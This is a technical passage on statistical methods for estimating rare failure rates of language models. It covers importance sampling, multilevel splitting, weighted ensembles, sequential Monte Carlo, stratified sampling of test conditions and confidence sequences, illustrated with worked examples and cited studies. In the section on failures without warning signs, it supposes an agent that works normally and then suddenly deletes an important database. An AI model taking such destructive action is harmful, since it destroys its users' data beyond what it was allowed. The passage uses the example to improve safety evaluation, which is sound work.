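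Extrapolation was much closer in the first two rows, but it does not protect against missing a form of failure. If one form becomes common along the family while another stays at a constant low rate, the logarithm of the total rate curves upwards. A tangent to that curve lies below it everywhere else, so the estimate is too low. Near the point where almost every output fails, the curve bends the other way and the estimate is too high. Reichherzer and colleagues concede that their introductory example succeeded partly by luck.

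Disagreement between the two estimates from one batch is a warning. In the first row they differ by a factor of 100, which should prompt the evaluator to look for missing forms. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both estimates are far too low in the third row.

The published intervals also allow a rough check of coverage. For the 12 function rates, the 95% interval is consistent with the direct count 10 times for reweighting and 7 times for extrapolation, while accurate intervals would be expected to be consistent 11 or 12 times. This is only an indication, because several of the rates come from the same task. Like the other two studies, this one mainly tests its estimates by measuring their error against a reference.

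Making failures even more common during sampling can make the estimates less accurate. In a separate test on 35 rates, Reichherzer and colleagues moved the sampling setting further from the model of interest. The median error stayed at a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At a more moderate setting, a single sequence had supplied 99.1% of the estimate for that same rate, and it did not appear among the 1,024 outputs at the more extreme setting.

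### Capping the weights

Hesterberg's remedy for very large weights is a defensive mixture, which includes the tested model in the proposal. For each sample, the evaluator draws the whole output from the tested model with probability $a$ and from the original proposal otherwise. The mixture produces output $y$ with probability $aP(y)+(1-a)Q(y)$, so the weight is

$$w(y)=\frac{P(y)}{aP(y)+(1-a)Q(y)}\le\frac{P(y)}{aP(y)}=\frac{1}{a}.$$

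No output can have a weight above $1/a$, and the variance for a rare failure can't exceed about $1/a$ times that of plain Monte Carlo. Hesterberg generally uses a share $a$ between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger values when the proposal may be poor.

In the example with two ways of failing, a share of 0.1 lowers the weight of the second way from 70 to about 9, and the variance from 49 times that of plain Monte Carlo to about 6 times. But 500 samples still miss the second way 99.6% of the time, and the usual interval still excludes the true rate.

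The evaluator knows that every sample contributes between 0 and 10, so methods for bounded quantities apply, such as the Gaffke interval described earlier. The resulting upper limit of about 6% is valid, but it is 600 times the true rate and ten times the 0.6% that the rule of three would give for 500 ordinary runs without a failure. Only about 50 of the 500 samples come from the tested model, and the limit is about what those 50 would give alone.

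Angell and colleagues instead blend the two models' probabilities at each token. Each token's ratio is then at most $1/a$, but the weight is a product of $L$ such ratios, so its cap is $(1/a)^L$, or about $10^{15}$ with equal shares and 50 tokens. The estimate stays unbiased because the proposal can produce every output that the tested model can, but the cap is too high to limit the variance in practice. Returning to the tested model after $t$ tokens lowers the cap to $(1/a)^t$, which is useful only if $t$ is very small.

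### A limit that holds for every proposal

A better proposal can't eliminate the problem of unseen failures. If we divide the tested model's possible outputs into groups that each have a small total probability $\varepsilon$ under that model, we get $1/\varepsilon$ groups. Their probabilities under the proposal add up to 1, so at least one group must have a probability of $\varepsilon$ or less under the proposal. The division is only approximate because an output can't be split between groups, but it is close if every output is much less likely than $\varepsilon$.

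Suppose that the outputs in this group are exactly the ones that fail. The true failure rate is then $\varepsilon$, and the chance that $n$ samples from the proposal contain no failure is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. As in the rule of three, this chance is more than 5% whenever $\varepsilon$ is below about $3/n$. If the evaluator reports an upper limit below about $3/n$ after every clean result, then for some possible failure the limit is too low more than 5% of the time. Without assumptions about which outputs fail, importance sampling therefore can't rule out any failure rate that the same number of ordinary runs couldn't.

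The argument also applies when the sample contains failures, because it may still miss another group of failing outputs. Phi-4's estimated rate of 5 in a trillion on one query, mentioned earlier, came from at most 1,000 samples. It may be a good estimate for the kinds of harmful answer that the proposal produces, but without further assumptions, the total rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

Some assumptions are easy to justify. If 90% of a model's outputs are the same refusal, word for word, the evaluator can judge that text once and use a proposal that never produces it. All the samples then come from the other 10% of outputs, and the upper limit when no sample fails drops from $3/n$ to $0.3/n$. Lowering the limit much further requires an assumption about the failures themselves. If no failing output has a weight above $B$, the upper limit when no sample fails is $3B/n$. In the example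 with two ways of failing, an evaluator who estimated $B$ from the observed weights would get 0.00006, while the correct value is 70.

Lower limits don't have this problem, because unseen failures can only add to the rate. The evaluator can set a maximum weight in advance and reduce any larger weight to it, which can only lower the average. With a maximum of 0.00006 in the same example, 250 failures in 500 samples give a 95% lower limit of about 2.8 in 100,000, which is valid whatever other failures exist. With 500 ordinary runs, the evaluator would see no failures 95% of the time, and the lower limit would then be zero.

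## Can a rare failure be reached in stages when direct search never finds it?

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution that already produces failures, and an evaluator who has never seen a failure may not know how to build that distribution. If the search for failures finds nothing, the estimate is zero, whatever the true rate. Staged methods try to avoid this problem by scoring how close an output comes to failing, then moving towards failure in steps that are each fairly likely.

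### Estimating how often a rare token comes up

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned the problem into a test with known answers. They fed random inputs to three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and asked how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next token. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish text fragments, with every token drawn independently. The models always picked their top token, so the inputs were the only source of randomness. Each input is therefore a condition under which the model either always or never fails, and the quantity to estimate is the grid-average rate.

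For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random inputs and selected 256 tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls. With that many calls, plain sampling would produce a 1-in-100,000 token about half the time, and a 1-in-a-billion token in about one of every 15,000 runs of that size.

Two of their four methods search for inputs that produce the target token, then reweight them as in ordinary importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling changes how often each token appears at each position, favouring tokens that raise the target's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability). It treats the positions separately, so it can miss combinations, such as a target that scores highly only when the last two input tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes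 a random walk through whole inputs, proposing to replace one token at a time. It accepts or rejects each change so that, in the long run, inputs with a high target logit come up more often by a known factor.

The other two methods do not search for a triggering input. Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the model's activations just before the output layer for $n$ ordinary inputs. It splits each activation vector into a component along a direction that leads to the target token and a remainder. Pairing every component with every remainder gives $n^2$ artificial vectors, about 4.3 billion for 65,536 inputs, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. The estimate is accurate if components and remainders are independent, but the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the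 highest logit, and uses the curve's tail to estimate how often the target has the highest logit.

The two search methods did best, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The bell-curve method was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Searching each position separately worked better on the smaller models, while the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

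Even so, the searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Their estimate is a weighted count of the triggering inputs they find, so it is zero when they find none. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but the rate of that hash is easy to estimate at about 1 in $2^{256}$, because the hash behaves like a random number.

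The zeros also complicated the comparison. For a true rate $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1,$$

which is infinite when $\hat p=0$. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates of other tokens before scoring them. An evaluator facing an unknown rate would have no such curve.

### One in a million as six steps of one in ten

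Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It needs a score $S$ that rises as an output gets closer to failure, and a series of levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K$, the last of which is failure itself. With $L_0=-\infty$, the failure rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$p=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(S\ge L_k\mid S\ge L_{k-1}).$$

Suppose a condition in the constructed grid fails once in a million runs and a suitable score exists. The evaluator draws 1,000 outputs, scores them, and sets $L_1$ at the score that the top 100 reach. The evaluator discards the other 900 and copies the top 100 until there are 1,000 again, then makes random changes so that the copies differ. The evaluator rejects any change that would take an output below $L_1$, and accepts the others in a way that preserves the tested model's relative probabilities. The top tenth of this set determines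 $L_2$, and so on. After six rounds the level reaches failure, and the estimate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

Each stage adds error. If every stage starts with $N$ independent outputs, of which a share $p_0$ reaches the next level, the relative variance of the product is

$$\left(1+\frac{1-p_0}{Np_0}\right)^{K}-1\approx\frac{K(1-p_0)}{Np_0}.$$

With 1,000 outputs per stage, the estimate for one stage has a relative standard error of 9.5%, and the product of six stage estimates has a relative standard error of 23%. The product's error grows with the square root of the number of stages, but adding stages also makes each one easier. The table shows how many outputs are needed in total to reduce the product's relative standard error to 10%.

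| Stages | Rate at each stage | Outputs needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 89,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 10 | 32,500 |
| 12 | 1 in 3.2 | 31,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 2 | 40,000 |

Six stages would fit within the grid's budget of 50,000 runs, although they would measure only one of its 240,000 conditions.

These figures are optimistic, because the outputs in later stages descend from a few survivors and are independent only if the random changes move them far enough apart. The count also leaves out the extra model calls those changes require. Systematic errors multiply across stages, so if the estimated rate is 20% too high at each of six stages, the product is about three times too high.

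*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies this scheme to prompt-response pairs. It sets each new level so that a fixed share of the current pairs reaches it, and keeps the pairs from every stage as examples of increasingly severe behaviour.

### Splitting inside the model's activations

Text is hard to change gradually because it consists of separate tokens, so Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to activations. They tested their method, GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), on Wu and Hilton's tokens. It starts from the activation vectors that ordinary inputs produce just before the output layer. Each vector's score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target becomes the top choice when the score reaches zero. At each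 stage, the surviving vectors take small random steps that drift towards typical activations, and the method rejects any step that takes the score below the current level.

This requires a formula for how probable each vector is. Parulekar and Liu fit a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, to the activations from ordinary inputs. GA-AMLS estimates the failure rate under this distribution, which can differ most from the real one in the tails. Some of the vectors it reaches may not correspond to any possible input. Parulekar and Liu call the estimates diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds.

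They also replaced Wu and Hilton's penalty with one that stays finite at zero:

$$B(p,\hat p)=\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents an infinite penalty, and $\alpha$ determines how much more heavily the formula penalizes underestimates than overestimates. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible and $\alpha=1.5$, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. At $\alpha=2$, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's penalty, which is 4.8 times as large for the underestimate. When the estimates are off by a factor of 100 instead, the underestimate's penalty is 26 times as large.

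The best estimator depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. At $\alpha = 2$, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than GA-AMLS. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and setting $\alpha = 2$ penalizes overestimates only lightly.

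Parulekar and Liu suggest that the method that overestimates may be preferable for audits of catastrophic risks. That is reasonable when choosing between two estimates, but a method that tends to overestimate can still underestimate, so its estimates aren't upper limits. The tendency comes from the shape of the activations in these small models and might not carry over to a larger one.

Noise in the true rates can't explain most of the estimators' errors. The rarest tokens appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference inputs, so their rates have a relative standard error of about 48%. But the errors varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4 to more than 1,000.

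### Giving promising partial outputs more chances

A language model generates text from left to right, so an evaluator can also split outputs before they are finished. The Weighted Ensemble method of Liu and colleagues pauses generation at several checkpoints and sorts the partial outputs into bins meant to separate those more likely to fail from the rest. It then gives every occupied bin about the same number of continuations.

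Suppose four partial outputs each have a weight of 1/4, and three look harmless while one looks likely to fail. The three harmless outputs go in one bin and the suspicious one in another, and each bin has room for two outputs. The method replaces the suspicious output with two copies, each with a weight of 1/8, and draws two of the harmless three, giving each a weight of 3/8. Each bin's total weight stays the same. The tested model still generates every new token, and the final estimate is the total weight of the finished outputs that fail. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, but poor bins increase its variance.

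Liu and colleagues tested this on toxic stories from TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories. For one prompt, about a million ordinary runs gave a toxicity rate of 1.24 in 100,000. They then gave each method 14,336 samples per estimate and repeated the estimates with 40 random seeds. The best version of Weighted Ensemble in the comparison sorts outputs first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score. Efficiency in the table is the variance of plain sampling divided by the method's variance. This formula reproduces the published gains for Weighted Ensemble and gives the figures for the other methods.

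| Method | Average estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation | Estimates of zero | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then toxicity | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, toxicity only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.47 |
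| Importance sampling by Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.63 |

The best version nearly always finds a failure where plain sampling usually finds none, but it only halves the variance of the estimate. Many of its estimates are too low, and a few large ones raise the average. That average is within 5% of the reference rate, but this is partly luck, because the average has a standard error of about 25% and the reference rate is based on only 13 failures.

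Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage if the definition of failure changes after the test. For another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their existing samples. The reference rate rose to 29 in 100,000. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which was set up for the old definition, gave an estimate of 11 in 100,000, while a Weighted Ensemble version gave 28.5.

### Learning which partial outputs lead to failure

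Sequential Monte Carlo carries a population of partial samples forward, copying some and dropping others along the way. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) brought a version with learned guidance to language models. A twist function $\psi_t$ gives each partial output $y_{1:t}$ a positive number, and the method keeps partial outputs roughly in proportion to

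$$P(y_{1:t})\,\psi_t(y_{1:t}).$$

The ideal twist is the probability that a partial output will end in failure. With it, the population would contain only the beginnings of failed outputs, in the right proportions. But Yang and colleagues point out that before the first token, this probability is the failure rate the evaluator wants to estimate.

In practice the twist is a trained approximation. The estimate is unbiased even if the twist is inaccurate, and *Foresight* (2026), which uses twists for rare events in general, notes that any positive twist will do. It trains a classifier to recognise states that lead to the rare event. Using the classifier only as a twist prevents miscalibration from biasing the estimated rate and provides an error bar, which using the classifier's output directly as the estimate would not.

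Training the twist for a language model usually requires examples of failure, which the evaluator lacks. *Foresight* gets its examples by starting simulations at the rare event and reversing the paths that lead away from it, but text generation has no obvious equivalent. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) adds self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own outputs. Four of the five researchers behind Weighted Ensemble had earlier worked on adding levels to twists, in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (August 2026). They group that method with those that build a proposal, and present Weighted Ensemble as a way to avoid the extra training.

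### Rewriting one output again and again

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a method from physics called transition path sampling. It starts with a finished output, cuts it at some point, and generates a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version so that outputs $y$ appear, in the long run, with probability proportional to

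$$e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}P(y),$$

where $\phi$ is a score and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the chain favours extreme values. Dorman and colleagues run chains at several values of $\lambda$, some close to ordinary outputs and others far into the tail. A procedure called MBAR combines all the samples and solves for the unknown constants that link the chains, which gives probabilities under the original model.

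The experiments with this method estimated how often TinyStories-8M, a model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. They also covered outputs to which the model assigned unusually high or low probability. Readability and probability scores both vary smoothly enough to show whether a rewrite has moved closer to the rare output.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known rates from their own experiments. It gave estimates for moderately rare events but found no failures for events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the method's small rewrites, which rarely move the chain from one group of failing outputs to another if everything in between scores badly.

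### Failures with no path towards them

All these methods depend on a score that rises before the failure happens, but many failures happen without such a warning. An agent might work normally for an hour and then delete an important database with one command. Whether it deleted the database is a clear yes-or-no question, but no obvious score rises as the deletion gets closer. A toxicity score has a similar problem early in a story, when the text is still harmless whether or not the ending will be toxic.

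If splitting drops every partial output below a level, it misses the sudden failures that would have grown from those outputs, so its estimate is too low on average. Weighted Ensemble keeps some low-scoring outputs, so its estimate stays unbiased, but sudden failures become harder to detect.

Suppose a model fails in 4 out of a million runs. One of those 4 failures builds up gradually, and the other 3 come suddenly from partial outputs that look harmless. Weighted Ensemble keeps 1,000 partial outputs in ten bins of 100, and the harmless-looking bin holds 90% of the probability, so each output in it carries a weight of 0.9%. These 100 outputs produce a sudden failure about once in 3,000 repetitions, which raises the estimate to 0.9%, more than 2,000 times the true rate. In nearly all other repetitions, the estimate is at best about 1 in a million, a quarter of the true rate. Plain sampling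 with 1,000 runs would produce a sudden failure nine times as often.

A broad score is therefore safer than a precise one. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a step that every failure must include, such as issuing a delete command, even if most outputs with that step are harmless. Those harmless outputs waste samples, but a failure that the score doesn't cover may never appear. The approach works only if the evaluator can name a step common to all the failures, including those nobody has thought of.

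### Why a few repetitions look too good

Outputs within one staged run share ancestors, so treating them as independent would make an interval too narrow. Repeating the whole procedure with new seeds is safer, because the repetitions are independent. Liu and colleagues report the spread across such repetitions, using 40 for the stories and five for harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. They also prove that the distribution of the Weighted Ensemble estimate approaches a bell curve as the number of partial outputs grows, but for a rare failure this may take far more partial outputs than anyone can run. Dorman and colleagues instead use bootstrap intervals, which can't account for a group of failures that their chains never reached.

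Five repetitions are too few to measure the uncertainty of a skewed estimate. Imagine an unbiased method that gives 0.4 times the true rate in 99% of repetitions and about 60 times the true rate in the other 1%. All five repetitions would give the low value 95% of the time, and an interval based on their spread would then have zero width and miss the true rate. Even 40 repetitions would all give the low value 67% of the time. It takes about 300 repetitions to have a 95% chance of seeing the high value at least once.

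The Llama results show signs of this. In the hate and harassment category, 10,000 ordinary runs gave a reference failure rate of 3.8%. The five estimates from twisted sequential Monte Carlo averaged 0.79% with a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points, so a standard 95% interval would run from about 0.3% to 1.3%. All four methods tested averaged below the reference rates in both this category and disinformation. Failures are not rare in either category, and 1,024 ordinary runs, the budget each method had, would have produced 27 to 39 of them on average.

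Yang and colleagues used 64,000 samples to test each method on each event, enough for 500 repetitions of 128 samples. Even 500 repetitions can miss an extreme overestimate that occurs once in several thousand.

Repeating the sampling also can't reveal an error that every repetition shares. GA-AMLS gives similar estimates each time it is run on the same token, although its errors differ greatly between tokens. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to the fitted distribution of activations, which is the same in every repetition.

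Dividing an unbiased estimate by 20 gives a valid 95% lower limit on the true rate, even from a single repetition and however skewed the estimates are. The estimate can't be negative and its average is the true rate, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. For the toxic stories, the best Weighted Ensemble average of 1.29 in 100,000 gives a lower limit of about 6 in 10 million. Multiplying by 20 doesn't give an upper limit, because an unbiased estimate can be far too low in almost every repetition.

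## Can runs be steered toward the conditions that fail without biasing the rate?

Staged methods and importance sampling use thousands of runs on a single condition, so they can't measure the average failure rate over a grid of 240,000 conditions. To estimate that average, an evaluator can instead sample some conditions more often than others. Someone who has tested earlier versions of a model usually has some idea which conditions make it fail, and running those more often yields more failures from the same number of runs. The raw failure rate is then much too high, but the evaluator chose the sampling probabilities and can correct for them exactly.

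### A plan fixed in advance

Suppose a predictor flags 2,400 conditions of the constructed grid as risky. The flagged set contains 200 of the 240 worst conditions, 400 of the 2,160 that fail once in 1,000 runs, and 1,800 false alarms. The average failure rate is 8.5 in 1,000 in the flagged set and 2.5 in 100,000 among the other conditions.

If the evaluator gives each set half of the 50,000 runs, the flagged set produces about 213 failures and the rest of the grid produces fewer than one on average. About 0.43% of all runs then fail, which is 39 times the true grid-average rate. To correct this, the evaluator multiplies each set's observed failure rate by its share of the grid, 1% for the flagged set and 99% for the rest, and adds the results. The corrected estimate is unbiased and has a relative standard error of 29%, compared with 43% for plain Monte Carlo.

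The same correction works when every condition has its own chance of selection. If condition $c$ has weight $w_c$ in the average and the evaluator draws it with probability $q_c$, the inverse-probability estimator is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{w_{c_t}}{q_{c_t}}\,Y_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the condition drawn for run $t$ and $Y_t$ is 1 if that run fails. With half the runs in each set, a failure in the flagged set counts as 0.02 of a failure and one outside it as 1.98. This is the reweighting identity from importance sampling, applied to conditions instead of outputs. It is easier to use here, because the evaluator needs no token probabilities and the weights don't multiply up over a long response. The only requirement is that every condition that can fail has some chance of selection.

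### How to split the runs

An even split is not the best one. If group $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of the grid and has an average failure rate $p_h$, the variance of the estimate is smallest when the number of runs in each group follows

$$n_h\propto W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}.$$

Neyman allocation sets the number of runs per condition roughly in proportion to the square root of the group's failure rate, so a group whose failure rate is 100 times higher gets only about ten times as many runs per condition. In the example, about 16% of the runs go to the flagged conditions, which lowers the relative standard error to 24%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about three times as many runs for the same precision.

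The other 84% of the runs go to conditions that the predictor did not flag, because it missed some that fail. The 40 worst unflagged conditions are scattered among 237,560 others. The unflagged conditions contribute 23% of the grid-average rate, but even under the best split they account for 84% of the variance. If the predictor had flagged those 40 conditions instead of 40 false alarms, the best split would reach 16%.

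An evaluator who could sort all the conditions into their three true groups would do better, with a relative standard error of 6.4%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 44 times the budget to match that. Even with perfect sorting, 63% of the runs would go to the conditions that fail once in a million, because there are so many of them.

In practice nobody knows the rates that the formula requires, and using estimates instead is risky. A pilot of 5,000 runs outside the flagged set would find no failures 88% of the time. In that case the estimated rate there would be zero, and Neyman allocation would assign no further runs to that part of the grid.

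Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, get their predictions from the results of earlier models on the same benchmark. If $\hat p_j$ is the predicted chance that the new model answers question $j$ correctly, each query contributes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_j+\frac{z_i-\hat p_i}{N q_i}$$

to the estimate, where $N$ is the number of questions, $i$ the question drawn, $q_i$ its chance of selection and $z_i$ the result. The first term is the predicted average and the second corrects it. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are terrible, although bad predictions make it noisier. If the true chances $p_i$ were known, the best $q_i$ would be proportional to $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, the same rule as Neyman allocation for single questions.

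On two benchmark suites, this method matched the interval width of uniform sampling with up to five times fewer queries. Subtracting a prediction helps when success is common and partly predictable. It would help much less with rare failures. Even in the worst conditions of the constructed grid, the predicted failure rate should be only 0.1, so subtracting it from an observed failure, counted as 1, would still leave 0.9.

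### The interval can get worse as the estimate improves

In the evenly split plan, the 25,000 runs outside the flagged set produce no failures 53% of the time. When that happens, the estimate is based on the flagged conditions alone and is typically 23% too low. Its estimated standard error is also very small, because about 213 failures give a precise flagged rate and the other set appears to have no variance. In these cases, the usual 95% interval almost always lies entirely below the true rate, so its overall coverage is less than 50%.

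To get a valid 95% interval for the overall rate, the evaluator calculates a 97.5% Clopper-Pearson interval for each set, multiplies its limits by the set's share of the grid, and adds the lower limits together and the upper limits together. The two sets' intervals both contain their true rates at least 95% of the time, so the combined interval contains the overall rate at least that often. Under the best split, a typical result is 66 failures in the flagged set and one outside it, which gives an interval of 6 to 26 in 100,000. Five failures in 50,000 plain runs gave an interval of 3 to 23 in 100,000.

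Steering has therefore doubled the lower limit without improving the upper one. Combining the limits in a better way than adding them could narrow the interval somewhat. But most of the upper limit comes from the unflagged conditions, which got fewer runs than they would have under plain sampling.

### A minimum chance for every condition

The simplest protection against a bad predictor is to spread a fixed share $a$ of the runs over the whole grid in proportion to $w_c$ and steer only the rest. Each condition's chance of selection is then at least $aw_c$, which caps the weights at $1/a$, as in Hesterberg's defensive mixture. Even with a useless predictor, the variance is at most about $1/a$ times that of plain Monte Carlo.

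The table shows the effect on the constructed grid when all the steered runs go to the flagged set.

| Share of runs spread over the whole grid | Largest weight | Relative standard error | Chance of no failures outside the flagged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 43% | 29% |
| 85% | 1.2 | 24% | 35% |
| 50% | 2 | 29% | 54% |
| 10% | 10 | 64% | 88% |
| 5% | 20 | 91% | 94% |
| 1% | 100 | 203% | 99% |

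Even if a predictor finds five-sixths of the worst conditions, an evaluator who sends 90% of the runs to the conditions it flags gets a less precise estimate than one who ignores it. Sending 85% gives practically all of the available benefit. In this case, sending too few runs to the flagged conditions hurts precision far less than sending too many.

A small minimum chance of being sampled also makes guaranteed intervals very wide. Wu and colleagues spread 5% of their sampling evenly by default, which caps the weights at 20. They calculate that a simple guaranteed interval from 1,200 queries would extend 1.57 on either side of the estimate, which is more than the full range of accuracy, from 0 to 1. They instead use a bell-curve interval, whose coverage approaches 95% only as the number of queries grows.

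### Learning where the failures are

The cross-entropy method learns the sampling chances from the failures themselves. It starts with a uniform distribution over the levels of each factor and draws a batch of conditions. It keeps the runs that failed and looks at which levels they had. If $Q_i(j)$ is the current chance of drawing level $j$ of factor $i$, the new target is the weighted share of failures with that level:

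$$Q_i'(j)=\frac{\sum_{\text{failed runs}}w\,\mathbf 1[\text{factor } i \text{ is at level } j]}{\sum_{\text{failed runs}}w}.$$

Each $w$ is the condition's weight in the average divided by its current chance of selection, so a condition doesn't count for more just because the method selects it more often. The chances then move part of the way towards the target, and the next batch begins. After the last batch, the learned chances serve as the proposal for an inverse-probability estimate.

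In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this on school maths problems. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy. They turned nine problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, with about 100,000 versions of each. They gave these to three models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b with little reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The models answered each input between 4 and 24 times, and an input counted as a failure if the majority vote was wrong.

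The failures were concentrated in particular versions of the problems. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In another, 86% of the Qwen model's failures came from recipes with a ratio ending in one cup of water, where Qwen kept converting cups to teaspoons unnecessarily. Names and places made almost no difference.

Kim and colleagues (ICML 2026) report that steering reached the same interval width as uniform sampling with up to 156 times fewer inputs. That figure comes from Gemini on one template, with 16 votes and 10% of the final sampling spread uniformly. The median factor was 4.6 and the second highest was 17 across 17 combinations of model and template, using the same 10% and the largest number of votes tested for each model. The factor for Gemini on the same template was 1.06 with four votes.

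The number of votes matters because voting removes failures that happen by chance and leaves those that a particular input causes nearly every time. A safety evaluation usually counts single outputs, and an attacker needs only one bad output rather than a majority. Kim and colleagues expect the method to be less effective without voting.

They checked coverage, which few studies of rare failures do. They repeated each setting 100 times and compared the 99% intervals with a known rate, computed from a billion draws of stored answers. But they reported gains only for settings in which 98 to 100 of the intervals contained that rate. An evaluator with a new model has no known rate and can't tell whether the chosen setting would have passed. The lowest nonzero rate they estimated was 1.7 in 10,000, well above the 1 in 100,000 in the title. For combinations with no failures, they give an upper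 limit of 5.3 in a million, based on a million draws. This limit is too low because the draws reuse stored answers to about 100,000 problems and so carry less information than a million fresh runs.

On the constructed grid, the method would often make no progress in its first batch. Kim and colleagues use ten batches, which would take up the whole budget at 5,000 runs each. The first batch would contain no failures 58% of the time, and the method leaves the chances unchanged when that happens.

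It also learns about each factor separately, so it can only exploit failures that share levels. Suppose the 240 worst conditions all have the same language, system prompt and tool set-up, and one of two framings. If every batch had plenty of failures and the sampling moved in the 10% steps that Kim and colleagues use, about a fifth of the runs would reach those conditions after ten rounds, compared with one in a thousand at the start. If the 240 conditions were scattered over the grid at random, no level would have a much higher failure rate than the others, and the sampling would stay close to uniform.

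### Changing the plan after every run

An evaluator can also revise the sampling chances after each result, but this biases even the rate observed in a single condition. Suppose an evaluator runs a condition once and repeats it only if the first run fails. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10, there is a 90% chance of an observed rate of zero, a 9% chance of one half and a 1% chance of one. The observed rate averages 5.5%, about half the true rate, because a condition that passes its first run is never run again and its observed rate stays at zero.

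Inverse-probability weighting prevents this bias in the grid average, provided the evaluator sets each condition's chance of being picked for a run before seeing that run's result. The expected value of each weighted result then equals the true rate, whatever the earlier results were, so the mean over a fixed number of runs is unbiased.

The number of runs is often not fixed in advance, though, and an evaluator who watches the results come in will be tempted to stop once the interval looks good enough. Suppose the true failure rate is just above 1 in 10,000, and the evaluator makes plain random runs until the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound drops to 1 in 10,000. The evaluator can first stop after about 30,000 runs if none has failed, which happens 5% of the time. If one run has failed, the next chance to stop comes at about 47,000 runs, then at 63,000 with two failures, and so on. The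 probability of having wrongly certified the model is 7.6% after the second chance to stop and 12% after the fifth, at about 92,000 runs, and it keeps growing for as long as the evaluator continues.

A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with at most a 5% chance that any of them ever excludes the true rate, so the evaluator can stop at any time. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) constructs such sequences for evaluations in which the questions are also chosen adaptively.

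One of their constructions uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value $m$ of the average, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that $m$ is wrong. If $\Phi_t$ is the weighted result of run $t$, the gambler's wealth after $T$ runs is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1+\lambda_t(\Phi_t-m)\bigr).$$

The gambler picks the stake $\lambda_t$ before the run, making it positive to bet that the average is above $m$ and negative to bet that it is below. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, so no strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 units is then at most 5%. The evaluator rules out each value of $m$ once the wealth of the gambler betting against it reaches 20 units, and the remaining values form the confidence sequence.

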